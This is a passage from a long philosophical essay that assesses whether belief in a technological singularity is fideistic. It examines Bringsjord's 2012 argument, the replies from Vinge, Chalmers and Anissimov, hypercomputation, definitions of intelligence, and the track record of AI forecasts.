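Under this principle, a believer whose three premises each have a probability of 0.7 is not a fideist, although her prediction will probably fail. If one premise were at 0.5 and the other two nearly certain, the prediction would be considerably more likely to come true, yet the believer would count as a fideist. The principle therefore favours people who rely on several fairly likely steps, as many forecasters of the singularity do. An evidentialist would hold them to a stricter standard than the fideism paper's.

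Pollock accepts a weakest-link principle and defends it against this sort of calculation. If an engineer works out the size of a girder from a hundred independent measurements, each with a 99 percent chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct is only 37 percent. Yet engineers readily do this, and Pollock thinks they are justified.

Engineers can trust a bridge mainly because it doesn't depend on every measurement being exactly right. Most errors are small, some cancel out, and the girders are made stronger than the calculation requires. If one wrong measurement were enough to bring the bridge down, a 37 percent chance of success would be a good reason not to build it. A prediction that needs three stages to happen in turn is like a bridge with no such margin, since it fails if any stage fails, so multiplying the probabilities of the stages is the right method.

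The paper's scheme can also be too harsh, because it examines arguments one at a time, and several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a formula for independent witnesses. If each of *n* witnesses is *r* times more likely to report an event when it happened than when it didn't, their combined testimony multiplies the odds by *r*ⁿ. Suppose the odds of some event start at 1 to 100, and each witness is only twice as likely to report it if it happened. One witness raises the odds to 1 to 50. Ten witnesses multiply the original odds by 1,024, which makes the event about 91 percent likely, but someone who dismissed each witness in turn as unconvincing would still think it unlikely.

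The calculation works only if the witnesses are independent, and ten people who read the same newspaper story are not. This limits how much it can help believers in the singularity. Vinge and Kurzweil both based their dates largely on improvements in computer hardware, so their agreement counts for little more than a single forecast. A believer with several independent kinds of evidence could fairly ask critics to assess them together, but she would have to show that they are independent.

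### Vinge's reply

Vinge answered the paper in a short commentary printed after it. He wasn't surprised that pure rationalism could not establish the singularity, because he thought it was of little use outside mathematics. He wrote that even in computer science it works only in very simple situations. Scientists combine reasoning with observations and experiments designed to disprove as much as possible, as quickly as possible.

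Vinge admitted that people can rarely do this for progress in science and engineering. Planners therefore consider a range of scenarios, then watch for symptoms and benchmarks that show which one is coming true. He had followed his own advice in 1993, when he described what people would see if he was wrong.

His objection to pure rationalism is fair, as the eclipse shows. It doesn't refute weak rationalism, though, which requires only probable premises. An engineer could often meet that standard. His alternative is a sensible way to act, but like Chalmers's advice to think about a singularity in advance, it doesn't require anyone to believe S.

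He went further and said that some of the people involved may be "somewhat fideistic" and that this is "fine". He argued that if entrepreneurs had no fideism, they would have fewer failures, but the world would lose or postpone many wonderful innovations.

Entrepreneurs don't have to be fideists to take big risks. Suppose a founder can spend $1 million on a project with a 10 percent chance of earning $30 million. On average such a project brings in $3 million, so she has good reason to try even if she believes she will probably fail. Vinge may still be right that many founders would give up if they believed the true odds. When they fail, they and their investors bear the loss, and when they succeed everyone gets the invention. That would make overconfidence useful to the rest of us. But usefulness is only a practical reason for belief, like Pascal's wager, which "Belief in the Singularity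 Is Fideistic" sets aside.

### Whether "fideist" is the right word

A reader called Normal_Anomaly made a simpler objection in 2011, after someone posted the abstract in *[LINK] Charlie Stross*, the LessWrong discussion about the origins of transhumanism. The objection relies on the usual meaning of "fideist", someone who thinks she doesn't need evidence. Most believers in the singularity think they need evidence and have it, so at worst they are wrong.

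The abstract is open to a strong objection. In it, Bringsjord and Bringsjord defined fideism as the view that one ought to believe despite having no evidence, or even because of hard evidence against the claim. But they also promised to destroy the "purported abstract arguments" for S, which suggests that believers had offered some.

The 2012 definition, which uses the phrase "little or no evidence", is wider. It also adds the test that every argument for the claim has a premise that is counterbalanced or worse. This test depends on how good the arguments are, not on what the believer thinks of them. Someone who sincerely thinks she has ample evidence can therefore be a fideist in the paper's sense, so the objection no longer applies.

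Avoiding the objection in this way makes the test count some ordinary mistakes as fideism. An engineer might misplace a decimal point and conclude that a large dam will collapse in forty years. Her only argument would depend on a figure that her own measurements don't support. By the paper's test her belief would be fideistic, yet she would gladly give it up as soon as a colleague found the mistake. Most people would say that she had made an arithmetic error. The test also fits poorly with the rest of the definition, which still describes fideism as the view that one *ought* to believe without much evidence. The engineer doesn't hold that view, and neither does a believer in the singularity who would change her mind if her arguments failed.

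The wider definition also makes "fideism" a weaker insult. According to the 2012 paper, Descartes, Leibniz and other religious thinkers regarded fideism as little more than wishful, irrational thinking. That is a reasonable description of people who knowingly believe without evidence, but it doesn't necessarily fit everyone with a faulty premise. A person can make a mistake without wishing for the result, as the engineer did with the flood.

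Under its own definition of "fideist", the paper makes roughly Clifford's charge of insufficient evidence. That is still a serious criticism, with or without the word "fideist". To prove it against the argument they examine, the authors have to show that at least one of the argument's premises is no more than 50% likely to be true.

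## The 2012 charge applied to the case for a singularity

Bringsjord and his co-authors target Chalmers's argument and simplify its three premises: people will create AI; if there is AI, it will create AI+; and if there is AI+, it will create AI++. They accept that the conclusion follows. They then work down Chisholm's scale, arguing that the first premise is not certain, then not evident or beyond reasonable doubt, and finally not even probable. They also argue that believers can't explain what superhuman intelligence would be. Nobody can perceive a machine that doesn't exist yet, so if these arguments succeed, fideism is the only one of the paper's three grounds that remains.

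The shortened version leaves out Chalmers's conditions, "before long" and "absent defeaters". A nuclear war that ended all AI research would falsify the new first premise but not his. This omission is partly excusable, because S is the claim that the machines will arrive within a century, with no conditions attached. Anyone who uses Chalmers's argument to support S has to add that nothing will intervene and that each stage will be quick enough. But the 2012 paper also leaves out his reasons for the premises, such as brain emulation and extendible methods. This is more serious, because no one can grade a premise fairly without looking at the reasons for it.

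### Minds that compute more than computers

The 2012 paper argues that the first premise isn't certain by supposing that human minds can do something no ordinary computer can. The idea relies on work by Alan Turing, who in 1936 described an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, following a finite list of rules. This device, called a Turing machine, can carry out any calculation that a laptop can, only more slowly.

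There are problems that no Turing machine can solve. The best known is the halting problem, which is to work out whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose a program, H, always predicted this correctly. Someone could then write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would stop when given its own text. D runs for ever if H predicts that the program would stop, and stops if H predicts that it would run for ever. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever H predicts about it. H is therefore wrong about D, so a program that always predicts correctly can't exist.

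Hypercomputation means computing what no Turing machine can. In *Infinite Time Turing Machines* (2002), the mathematician Joel David Hamkins mentions a machine that takes half a second over its first step, a quarter of a second over its second, and so on, completing infinitely many steps in one second. Such a machine could run any program and write a 1 in a reserved square if the program stopped. A blank square after one second would mean that the program never stops. Infinite time Turing machines, which Jeff Kidder first defined in 1989 and Hamkins helped to develop, keep computing after infinitely many steps. *Infinite Time Turing Machines and their Applications* (2025) lists the ordinary halting problem among the problems they can solve.

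Nobody has built a hypercomputer, and Hutter notes that modern physics poses severe barriers to infinite computation in finite time. Like the speed explosion, the accelerating machine relies on a series of steps that each take half as long as the last. Chalmers accepted that physics would end the series early in the case of the speed explosion.

The argument rests on three suppositions: human minds are hypercomputers, AI runs on ordinary computers, and a Turing machine could carry out the process of creating AI. According to the 2012 paper, these together imply that AI can never reach the human level. Since the suppositions don't contradict one another, it is consistent to deny the first premise, so the premise isn't certain.

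This is correct, but it is equally true of any claim that depends on how the world happens to be. "Canada will not exist next week" contradicts no axiom of logic or mathematics, so Canada's continued existence isn't certain either. The possibility of an asteroid strike would support the point just as well as hypercomputation does.

They then say that the same reasoning shows that none of the three premises is beyond reasonable doubt, and they call this "water-tight". But a consistent story isn't enough for a reasonable doubt. It is consistent to suppose that a defendant's unknown identical twin committed the murder, but jurors still convict unless somebody gives them a reason to believe the twin exists. A story in which AI never arrives also casts no doubt on the second and third premises, which concern only what will happen *if* there is AI or AI+.

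### The evidence for hypercomputing minds

The doubt is reasonable only if there is some evidence that minds are hypercomputers. The usual argument that they are comes from the philosopher J. R. Lucas and from Penrose, and *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (Against Professional Philosophy, 2025) still makes it. Kurt Gödel proved that if a computer can apply a sound set of rules for proving statements of arithmetic, those rules leave some true statement unproved. If a mathematician's mind worked by such rules, there would be a true statement that she couldn't prove, yet she can apparently see that it is true. Lucas and Penrose concluded that her mind doesn't work by any such rules.

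But to see that the statement is true, she has to know that the rules never lead to a false result. She might know this about the axioms in a textbook. A list of rules describing her own brain could run to billions of lines, and since she sometimes makes mistakes, the rules may well lead to false results.

Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion. According to Peter Koellner's 2018 abstract on PhilArchive, Gödel argued that either no machine can match the mind in mathematics or some mathematical truths are beyond even an idealised human mind. The logician Solomon Feferman found flaws in Penrose's version of the stronger argument, and Penrose accepted the technical corrections. In *Will AI Succeed?*, a draft for a debate book in which Bringsjord was to argue the other side, the computer scientist William Rapaport points out that only a mathematical argument could prove that thinking is not computable.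 No such argument has gained the general acceptance that the halting problem proof has.

Nor could any record of what someone has said or done prove that she is a hypercomputer. A person answers only finitely many questions in a lifetime, and an ordinary computer could in principle store all the answers in a table and read them out, though the table would be far too large to build. This also exposes a gap in the 2012 argument. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, and on that measure an ordinary computer could in principle equal a hypercomputing human.

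Someone might reasonably think there is a 5 percent chance that minds hypercompute. The first premise could still be up to 95 percent likely, so this doubt does little to make a believer a fideist.

### Replies from Anissimov and Chalmers

The futurist Michael Anissimov attacked this step in a commentary that Eden and colleagues printed after the paper. He could see no basis for the paper's claim that people are more powerful than Turing machines. He thought Occam's razor and decades of cognitive science favoured the view that the brain is a very large number of ordinary computing processes running in parallel. He suspected that the idea really came from "human exceptionalism", the intuition that people have something special that no machine could duplicate. On his account, people who feel this way then look for arguments to support it. He compared the intuition to older beliefs that an immaterial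 soul directs behaviour and that humans are separate from the animal kingdom.

Anissimov thus accuses the sceptics of relying on faith themselves. This is partly unfair to the authors, who in this paper only suppose that minds are hypercomputers. They need only suppose it to show that a premise isn't certain. But Bringsjord had also argued that the idea is true, in a 2003 book with Michael Zenzen subtitled "People Harness Hypercomputation, and More". If Anissimov is right about the evidence, anyone who confidently believes this is relying on a premise no better than the ones the authors criticise. His guess about motives still doesn't show that the idea is false, just as Kurzweil's hope of seeing his father again doesn't show that machines won't surpass human intelligence.

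Anissimov also appeals to the Church–Turing thesis, which says that a Turing machine can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following a fixed procedure. He adds that intelligence consists of many such procedures, which would make minds computable. Most cognitive scientists would agree with that premise, he says, but a believer in hypercomputing minds denies it.

Chalmers had to answer a similar argument in the 2012 symposium. In "Belief in the Singularity is Logically Brittle", Bringsjord argued that an ordinary computer can never create a hypercomputer, so a series that starts with ordinary AI can never reach AI++. He added that people are hypercomputers, so AI can't even reach the human level. Chalmers made four replies:

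- Intelligence isn't the same as computational class. If people are no more powerful than Turing machines, then mice, apes and Einstein are all in one class, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that people are near the top of it.
- An ordinary computer might still build a hypercomputer if physics allows one. The theory of computation limits what a program can produce from its own resources and digital inputs. It doesn't limit what a robot can assemble from materials that already behave in uncomputable ways.
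- There is little reason to think that people are hypercomputers, since the arguments from Gödel's theorem fail.
- If people are hypercomputers after all, engineers might build a machine that uses whatever natural processes make them so, which was also his answer to Penrose.

Simple machines already do something like what the second reply describes, though it sounds like a trick. A factory robot running an ordinary program could mount a Geiger counter next to a radioactive rock. The clicks would come at random times, and no program can generate true randomness from a fixed list of instructions. The robot would have built something whose output its own program couldn't calculate, although random clicks don't solve the halting problem.

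Only the fourth reply directly answers the fideism paper, which supposes that people are hypercomputers and that the process of creating AI is not. That combination is odd. If engineers' brains already use uncomputable processes, there needs to be a reason why their laboratories never could.

### Toddlers and programming students

The authors give a second reason why the first premise isn't evident. Claims are usually evident because people perceive them to be true, but the authors say nothing anyone can perceive suggests that human-level machines are coming. They write that a sharp toddler makes a mockery of any machine that tries to use language. They add that no machine could write a program to compute a function on the whole numbers from its standard mathematical description, even for functions as simple as those in introductory programming classes.

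No forecast can be evident in this sense, including the forecast of the 2045 eclipse, so the first premise would have failed this test no matter how well machines talked. The two examples are evidence only of how likely the premise is.

The toddler was a fair comparison in 2012, but it didn't show how far away success was. A sparrow could outfly any machine in 1902, a year before the Wright brothers' first powered flight, and also in 1502, four centuries before it.

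The programming test is harder to interpret. To find the smallest prime number larger than *n*, a program can try *n* + 1, *n* + 2 and so on until it reaches a prime. The same method works for any description of the form "the smallest number such that…", provided that a computer can check the condition and that such a number exists. Software could apply this method automatically long before 2012, although the resulting programs might be hopelessly slow. But "1 if program number *n* stops, and 0 if it doesn't" is also a proper mathematical description, and neither a student nor a machine can write a program for it, so nobody can pass the test if it covers every possible description.

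A sensible version would ask for a machine that does as well as a student on textbook exercises. Vinge replied in his commentary, "Tell me more!", because he thought 2012's computers and software could probably compete with people at this. He also complained that critics call milestones trivial only after machines have reached them. The paper had at least named two tests in advance, and they were good tests, because machines have since learned to converse and to write programs.

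### Two thousand years since Aristotle

The 2012 paper next considers a modest believer who says only that the premises are probable. It replies that AI began more than two thousand years ago with Aristotle's logic, yet computers still can't solve problems as well as a mediocre novice programmer, even though their hardware is much faster than the brain. The paper says it therefore seems "highly unlikely" that people will create AI, but concedes that this "isn't much of an argument".

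Its weakness is the starting date. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance that something will happen at least once in the next *m* years if it hasn't happened in the past *n*:

chance = m / (n + m + 1).

The rule assumes that the chance is the same every year and that nobody knew anything about it beforehand. About 2,360 years passed between Aristotle and 2012, so counting from him gives AI a 4 percent chance of arriving within the next century. Counting from 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a research field, gives 64 percent. Neither figure is a good forecast, because the amount of relevant work varied enormously from year to year. Aristotle had rules of inference but no machine to run them on, so the absence of AI in the centuries before computers is very weak evidence of what thousands of programmers could do with good hardware.

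Chalmers had answered a related objection from Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher who thought existing AI showed that the goal was far off. Chalmers agreed that this might cast doubt on predictions of AI within years, and perhaps within decades, but he didn't think it cast much doubt on a prediction of AI within centuries. S falls in between, so slow progress up to 2012 was more relevant to S than to Chalmers's own conclusion.

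"Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic" says even less about the second premise. It claims there is no reason to think AI could produce AI+, but doesn't discuss Chalmers's reason, that engineers can improve most methods of producing intelligence once they have them. He might be wrong, but by the paper's own test, a belief is fideistic only if every argument for it has a bad premise.

A footnote makes their position on the first premise more puzzling. In a 1992 book Bringsjord had "happily conceded" that a machine would one day pass the Turing test, though he gave no date and says any date would have been very conservative. He doesn't think passing would give a machine a mind like ours, but AI in Chalmers's sense requires only human-level behaviour. Someone who expects machines to pass a demanding Turing test is therefore close to accepting the first premise, and may disagree mainly about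 the timing.

In 2012, reasonable people could put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 above or below 50 percent. Chalmers put it at over one half, and someone more impressed by the toddler might have said 40 percent. The paper's scheme treats this modest disagreement as a difference in kind. If the first premise is 55 percent likely, a believer can be a weak rationalist, but at 45 percent she is a fideist.

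Some sceptics have gone much further. University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022) reports the view of Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith that incremental progress brings AI no closer, in practice, to what the human brain can do. They also say that the brain isn't a machine of any kind. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport replies that engineers need only make something that does the same job as the brain, not recreate it. Critics ask believers in the singularity what observation would change their minds, and anyone who holds that no amount of incremental progress counts should answer the same question.

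### Saying what superhuman intelligence is

The paper's last argument is more philosophical. Believers claim to know that machines will probably become more intelligent than people. If they know this, the paper argues, they must also know what the difference in intelligence consists of. The authors "scoured the writings" of believers for an account of this difference and found none. They ask which functions a superhuman machine could compute that a person couldn't.

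Pigliucci had made an earlier version of this complaint in Rationally Speaking (2009), after hearing Chalmers's talk. He objected that nobody could tell AI from AI+ without a way to measure intelligence. Chalmers had answered that his argument needed only some quantity "G" connected to a set of mental abilities, but admitted that "more work would have to be done". The distance between people and AI++ was also vague. Chalmers compared it to the distance between a mouse and a person, while Awret's summary of the same argument used ants.

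Vagueness of this kind doesn't prevent people from making comparisons. Cooks knew that a fire was hotter than a bath long before physicists explained heat as the motion of molecules. Hutter observes that people are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, "even if we cannot pinpoint exactly why". The authors themselves compare toddlers favourably with computers without saying which functions a toddler computes. If their rule were sound, they would have to withdraw that comparison.

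Their demand for a list of functions also relies on the wrong measure of intelligence. With enough time, paper and patience, an average person could carry out any computer program by hand, and so could Einstein, so by this measure the two are equally intelligent. *A computability argument against superintelligence* (2012), by the computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann, does rank minds by computing power, using a model with an infinite hierarchy of thinking systems, including some above the human level. One could therefore roughly meet the demand, but nobody needs such a description of superintelligence to recognise that one mathematician is better than another.

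Vinge offered a simpler answer, which he had called "weak superhumanity" in 1993. It is a machine that can pass a demanding Turing test and runs much faster than a human mind. At a thousand times human speed, it would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. Vinge called this weak because he expected superhuman intelligence to involve much more than speed, but he argued that it is as specific a goal as the Turing test.

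The 2012 paper had tried to rule out this kind of answer in advance. It imagines aliens who play perfect chess by searching every possible game on very fast hardware, and says that one "really wouldn't be that impressed" by them, because everyone has long known how to play perfect chess this way and only the speed is missing. Vinge agreed that the software of 2012 would not become superhuman just by running faster. But his example starts with a program that already thinks as well as a person. Speed then matters a great deal, since a medical researcher who finds a cure in a week is more useful than an equally careful one who needs a thousand weeks.

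Bringsjord still held his position in 2022. In Mind Matters' *Transcript 218 Selmer Bringsjord* (2022), he says that predictions based on speed reflect "some kind of hardware fetish", because the hard part is finding out which processes to run. Chalmers had made much the same point about software. This is a good reason to doubt predicted dates based on hardware trends, but it doesn't make weak superhumanity hard to understand.

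Hutter examines the difference between speed and intelligence more closely. If engineers sped up a simulated world together with everyone in it, the inhabitants would notice nothing and behave no more cleverly. If the engineers sped up only one inhabitant, she would have longer to think about each observation and would probably make better decisions, but she would receive less new information per hour of her own time. A biologist who thought a thousand times faster than normal would experience a three-day wait for cells to grow as more than eight years. Speed therefore helps most in subjects such as mathematics, where there is little to wait for.

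Hutter prefers a definition that he and Shane Legg published in 2007, in which intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

Υ = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V.

V is the agent's expected score in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. Simpler environments therefore get more weight. Suppose there were only three environments, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that scored 0.2 in the first two and a perfect 1 in the third would get 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.125 = 0.275. A generalist that scored 0.6 in each would get 0.525. This ranking fits the common opinion that a chess computer is less intelligent than a person who plays chess badly.

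Nobody can work out an exact score with this formula, because no program can calculate K in every case, for reasons closely related to the halting problem. Distances on the scale are also partly a matter of convention. Hutter shows that if a chess program's score, I, climbs steadily towards a maximum of 1, replacing the score with 1/(1 − I) makes the same progress look like a climb to infinity, without changing how programs rank. AI+, which only has to be above the human level, is therefore easier to define clearly than AI++, which has to be *far* above it.

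Despite these drawbacks, the formula is an account of how one agent can be more intelligent than another. It was in print five years before the fideism paper, and Chalmers counts Hutter among the wholehearted supporters of the singularity. The paper's claim that no such account existed was therefore wrong.

Most people now define artificial general intelligence and superintelligence more simply, by the work a machine can do. Good's 1965 definition, which the 2012 paper quotes in full, already did this. Such definitions let people test a machine by giving it the same tasks as human experts and comparing the results, though people still have to choose the tasks. The philosopher Daniel Dennett worried that any measure people devised would be centred on human beings, and Chalmers replied that it would then at least measure something people care about.

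"Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic" also rejects definitions based on tasks. It predicts that computers will soon be able to coordinate every car on the planet, but says such machines would still be "just fast processors". That answer is fair for a machine with one skill. But if it also applied to a machine that outdid every expert at science, law and engineering, no achievement would count as superhuman intelligence, and S would be impossible by definition.

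### A trilemma about the word "singularity"

A philosophical trilemma published in 2023 presses a related objection. It starts from the claim that "technological singularity" has a literal meaning, a metaphorical meaning or no meaning at all, and finds trouble for believers in each case:

- Taken literally, a singularity is a mathematical point of a kind that appears in theories but probably never in nature.
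- As a metaphor, the word means a technological upheaval that transforms civilisation. Believers then rely on graphs of exponential growth, but S-curves fit the same data equally well.
- If the word means nothing, then neither does the claim that a singularity is coming.

Chalmers can accept the first point, since he uses the mathematical singularity only as a metaphor. Under the trilemma, that simply moves him to the second option. The problem with that option is that the graphs don't show whether growth is exponential or follows an S-curve, but Chalmers's argument doesn't depend on those graphs. He needs a large, finite rise in intelligence, and an S-curve could provide one if its ceiling were high enough.

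The third point is a reasonable complaint about a word that people use in too many ways. For example, Harillo Pla (2026), in *Technological Singularity*, takes the singularity to be a scenario in which AI becomes uncontrollable. A computer virus of very modest intelligence might become uncontrollable, while a superintelligence might stay under control. The trilemma's author would like researchers to drop the term. Dropping it wouldn't affect S, which is about machines vastly more intelligent than people and doesn't contain the word "singularity". The author also agrees that superhuman machines might arrive even if all talk of a singularity is nonsense.

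### What depended on the evidence of 2012

Bringsjord and his co-authors end by saying that their conclusion "in no way implies" that S is false. They have religious friends who believe without rationalist or empiricist grounds, and they don't infer that those beliefs are false. It is therefore a misreading to cite the paper as proof that machines will never surpass people. But they also call it highly unlikely that people will create AI, and if they were right, S was improbable as well as badly supported.

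Two of their steps fail regardless of what anyone knew in 2012. A consistent story about hypercomputing minds can't by itself create a reasonable doubt, and people can know that one mind surpasses another without knowing what the difference consists in. The claim that AI was improbable, however, depended on what machines could do at the time. It was defensible in 2012, and the toddler and the programming exercises were relevant evidence for it. Now that machines can do both, someone who still holds it needs other evidence.

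"Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic" mostly addresses the first premise and offers no specific evidence against the third, that AI+ will lead to AI++. Chalmers thought his case might depend largely on the proportionality thesis behind that third premise, and he had given little evidence for it. A machine that talks and writes programs as well as people do supports the first premise, but it doesn't show that machines will keep improving by as much with each generation.

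## Telling a forecast from an article of faith

Astronomers expect an eclipse in August 2045, and that forecast barely passes the test that Bringsjord and his co-authors set for belief in the singularity. Forecasts therefore need a different test. Between 2010 and 2016, several people proposed testing the prediction of a singularity by comparing it with similar past predictions, checking how earlier AI forecasters had done, giving each step of the argument a probability, and asking what would show the prediction to be wrong.

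### Which past predictions to compare it with

Yudkowsky, in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), describes a group of students in Japan who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it. Asked when they had finished similar work, they said one day before the deadline. They could have made an accurate forecast by ignoring their plans and repeating that answer. Forecasters call this taking the outside view, and they call the past cases they consult the reference class.

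In 2010 a LessWrong user called taw applied this method to the singularity. He put it in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil". He said that no such belief had ever come true and that readers should therefore dismiss this one too.

Even if taw chose the right class, an unbroken record of failure doesn't reduce the chance of success to zero. By Laplace's rule, the chance of success after *n* failures is 1/(*n* + 2), so after a hundred failed prophecies, the next would have about a 1 percent chance of coming true.

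The bigger difficulty is choosing the class. The economist Robin Hanson classed the singularity with sudden increases in growth rates. By his figures, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the number of human hunters every 230,000 years, the number of farmers every 860 years, and the industrial economy most recently about every 15 years. Each new kind of growth was between 57 and 267 times faster than the one before. Another jump of that size would make the economy double every three to fourteen weeks, and Hanson himself estimated one to two weeks.

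Yudkowsky offered another class, which contained the origin of life and the moment when human designers began to do what only evolution had done before. Judging by this class, people who expect things to continue roughly as before will be badly wrong. He didn't rely on this class either. He called the exchange "reference class tennis", because each side can answer the other's comparison with a new one. Taw's class gives a chance near zero and Hanson's gives an economy that doubles in two weeks, so the answer depends largely on the choice of class.

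Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, later compared many reference classes systematically. His estimates of the chance that artificial general intelligence would cause human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which classes he used and how he combined them.

Yudkowsky also explained that the method works for essays because a student's next essay resembles her earlier ones about as closely as they resemble each other. Predicting it is like predicting the next ball from a barrel after seeing dozens drawn. Farming, steam engines and self-improving software aren't alike in this way.

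Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion with a single comparison. He thought the main issue was how well grounded each side's concepts were, and he asked about the track record of people who had reasoned with ideas like "intelligence" and "self-improving". This was a fair challenge, since nobody had measured how much an intelligent machine could improve itself. He had also answered the claim that nothing resembles the arrival of AI. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), a message to a mailing list, he suggested looking at cases in which someone had predicted an event and said it was too different from everything else to compare.

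*You are moving out of your reference class* (2025), a LessWrong post, revives Yudkowsky's warning that normal base rates can be "pathetically overconservative" when something unprecedented happens. That may be true of AI, but most people who promised a new world also thought theirs was unprecedented.

Past cases are still useful if a forecaster chooses them before looking up how they turned out, and then tries other reasonable choices. If the answer stays about the same, it deserves some trust. For the singularity, the answer changes enormously depending on which cases are chosen, which is a reason not to be confident that it will happen or that it won't.

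### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, studied a narrower group, people who had predicted AI. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. He used the middle of a range, the year by which someone thought AI was 50 percent likely, or the median for a group of experts.

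Some statements needed interpretation. "In about a hundred years" and "within about a hundred years" probably mean much the same thing, but AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* notes that this method could record them as fifty years apart.

The predicted dates for AI often differed by fifty years or more, but many clustered around twenty years after the prediction was made. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala labelled as expert, 21 gave a date 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33. A cynical explanation is that a date twenty years away makes a researcher's work look important but can't be proved wrong until late in that researcher's career.

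They reported that experts and non-experts were indistinguishable, and this became the study's best-known result. It was a mistake. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column showed whether a prediction relied on expert authority, and they took it to show whether the person was an expert. Good, Kurzweil and Moravec were each in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong repeated the analysis with people sorted by what they did:

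| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups differed, although some were very small. Researchers working on general intelligence were the most optimistic. They may have known more, but people who expect general AI soon are also more likely to choose to work on it.

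The study also compared these dates with 15 predictions that had already failed, and found that both sets were for a similar distance ahead. The similarity is weaker evidence against these forecasts than it seems, because any prediction that had already failed must have been fairly short-range. Someone who said in 1980 that AI would arrive by 2050 could not have been proved wrong by 2012.

The clustering is more interesting, because forecasters aiming at the same fixed date would give shorter waits as it approached. I. J. Good's wait grew from 16 years to 24. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and by 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, found the later date by checking the original sources. Good may have had a sound reason for the change, since eight years of slow progress had shown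 that the problem was harder than it looked.

AI Impacts looked for the same pattern in a cleaned version of the data, with 65 predictions. Forecasts made before and after 2000 put AI about equally far in the future, as one would expect if the date kept receding. But most of the forecasts were made within twenty years of each other, so the predicted wait had little time to shrink.

Muehlhauser also found that about 70 percent of the forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Because so many came from such a small circle, the 95 predictions are much weaker evidence than 95 independent ones would be.

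He also found that popular accounts exaggerate how overconfident the early researchers were. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent expected human-level machines within 20 years, but 42 percent thought they would take more than 50.

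People who make public predictions aren't typical of their colleagues. Those who expect an early date have more reason to announce it, and similar people tend to give later dates in surveys. AI Impacts estimates in *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* that such effects make public predictions less than a decade too early.

The same data can be used to test whether hope explains the dates. In 2007 Kevin Kelly proposed the Maes–Garreau law, which holds that forecasters expect a life-saving technology to arrive just before they would otherwise die. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the law were true, older people would also predict shorter waits, but AI Impacts found almost no correlation between age and waiting time (−0.017). Hope may have influenced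 Kurzweil's date, but it doesn't seem to have influenced forecasters in general.

Armstrong and Sotala's best explanation for the disagreement is lack of feedback. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether she was right and can learn from her mistakes, but most people who predict the arrival of AI never get that chance. They also have to predict insight, not just hard work. Engineers can estimate how long it takes to make chips smaller, but nobody could have said in 2012 when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Forecasters who derive a date from computer speed, as Vinge and Kurzweil largely did, assume that hard work is enough.

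This record is a good reason to distrust exact dates. It gives much less reason to think AI is far away, because people who can't estimate a date may guess too late as well as too early.

### Michael Nielsen's three probabilities

Someone who distrusts dates can still say how likely the event is within a long period. Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, considered the next hundred years and divided Vinge's scenario into three steps:

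- A: people build computers of at least human intelligence.
- B: those computers improve themselves rapidly and repeatedly until they far surpass people.
- C: this transforms the world beyond recognition.

As with Chalmers's premises, the probabilities multiply:

p(C) = p(A) × p(B given A) × p(C given B).

Nielsen asked which probabilities a person could hold without claiming to know more than anyone did, and didn't argue for exact ones. Giving human-level AI a 1 percent chance, for example, would require a deep understanding of how thought works and why computers can't reproduce it, while a 99 percent chance would require equal confidence that no obstacle remained. He reminded readers how easily people overestimate what they know. In a 1960 experiment, people who were 100 percent sure they could spell a word got it right only 80 percent of the time.

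| Step | Widest reasonable range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1–0.9 | 0.2–0.8 |
| B, given A | 0.1–0.9 | 0.2–0.8 |
| C, given B | 0.2–0.9 | 0.3–0.8 |
| All three | 0.002–0.729 | 0.012–0.512 |

The widest range runs from 1 in 500 to just over 70 percent, and Nielsen thought a moderate person would put the probability of the transformation between 1 and 50 percent. Almost all moderate people would therefore think it less likely than not. But those figures include step C, which an intelligence explosion doesn't need. Without it, the moderate range becomes 4 to 64 percent, so in 2011 a moderate person could expect an intelligence explosion or doubt it.

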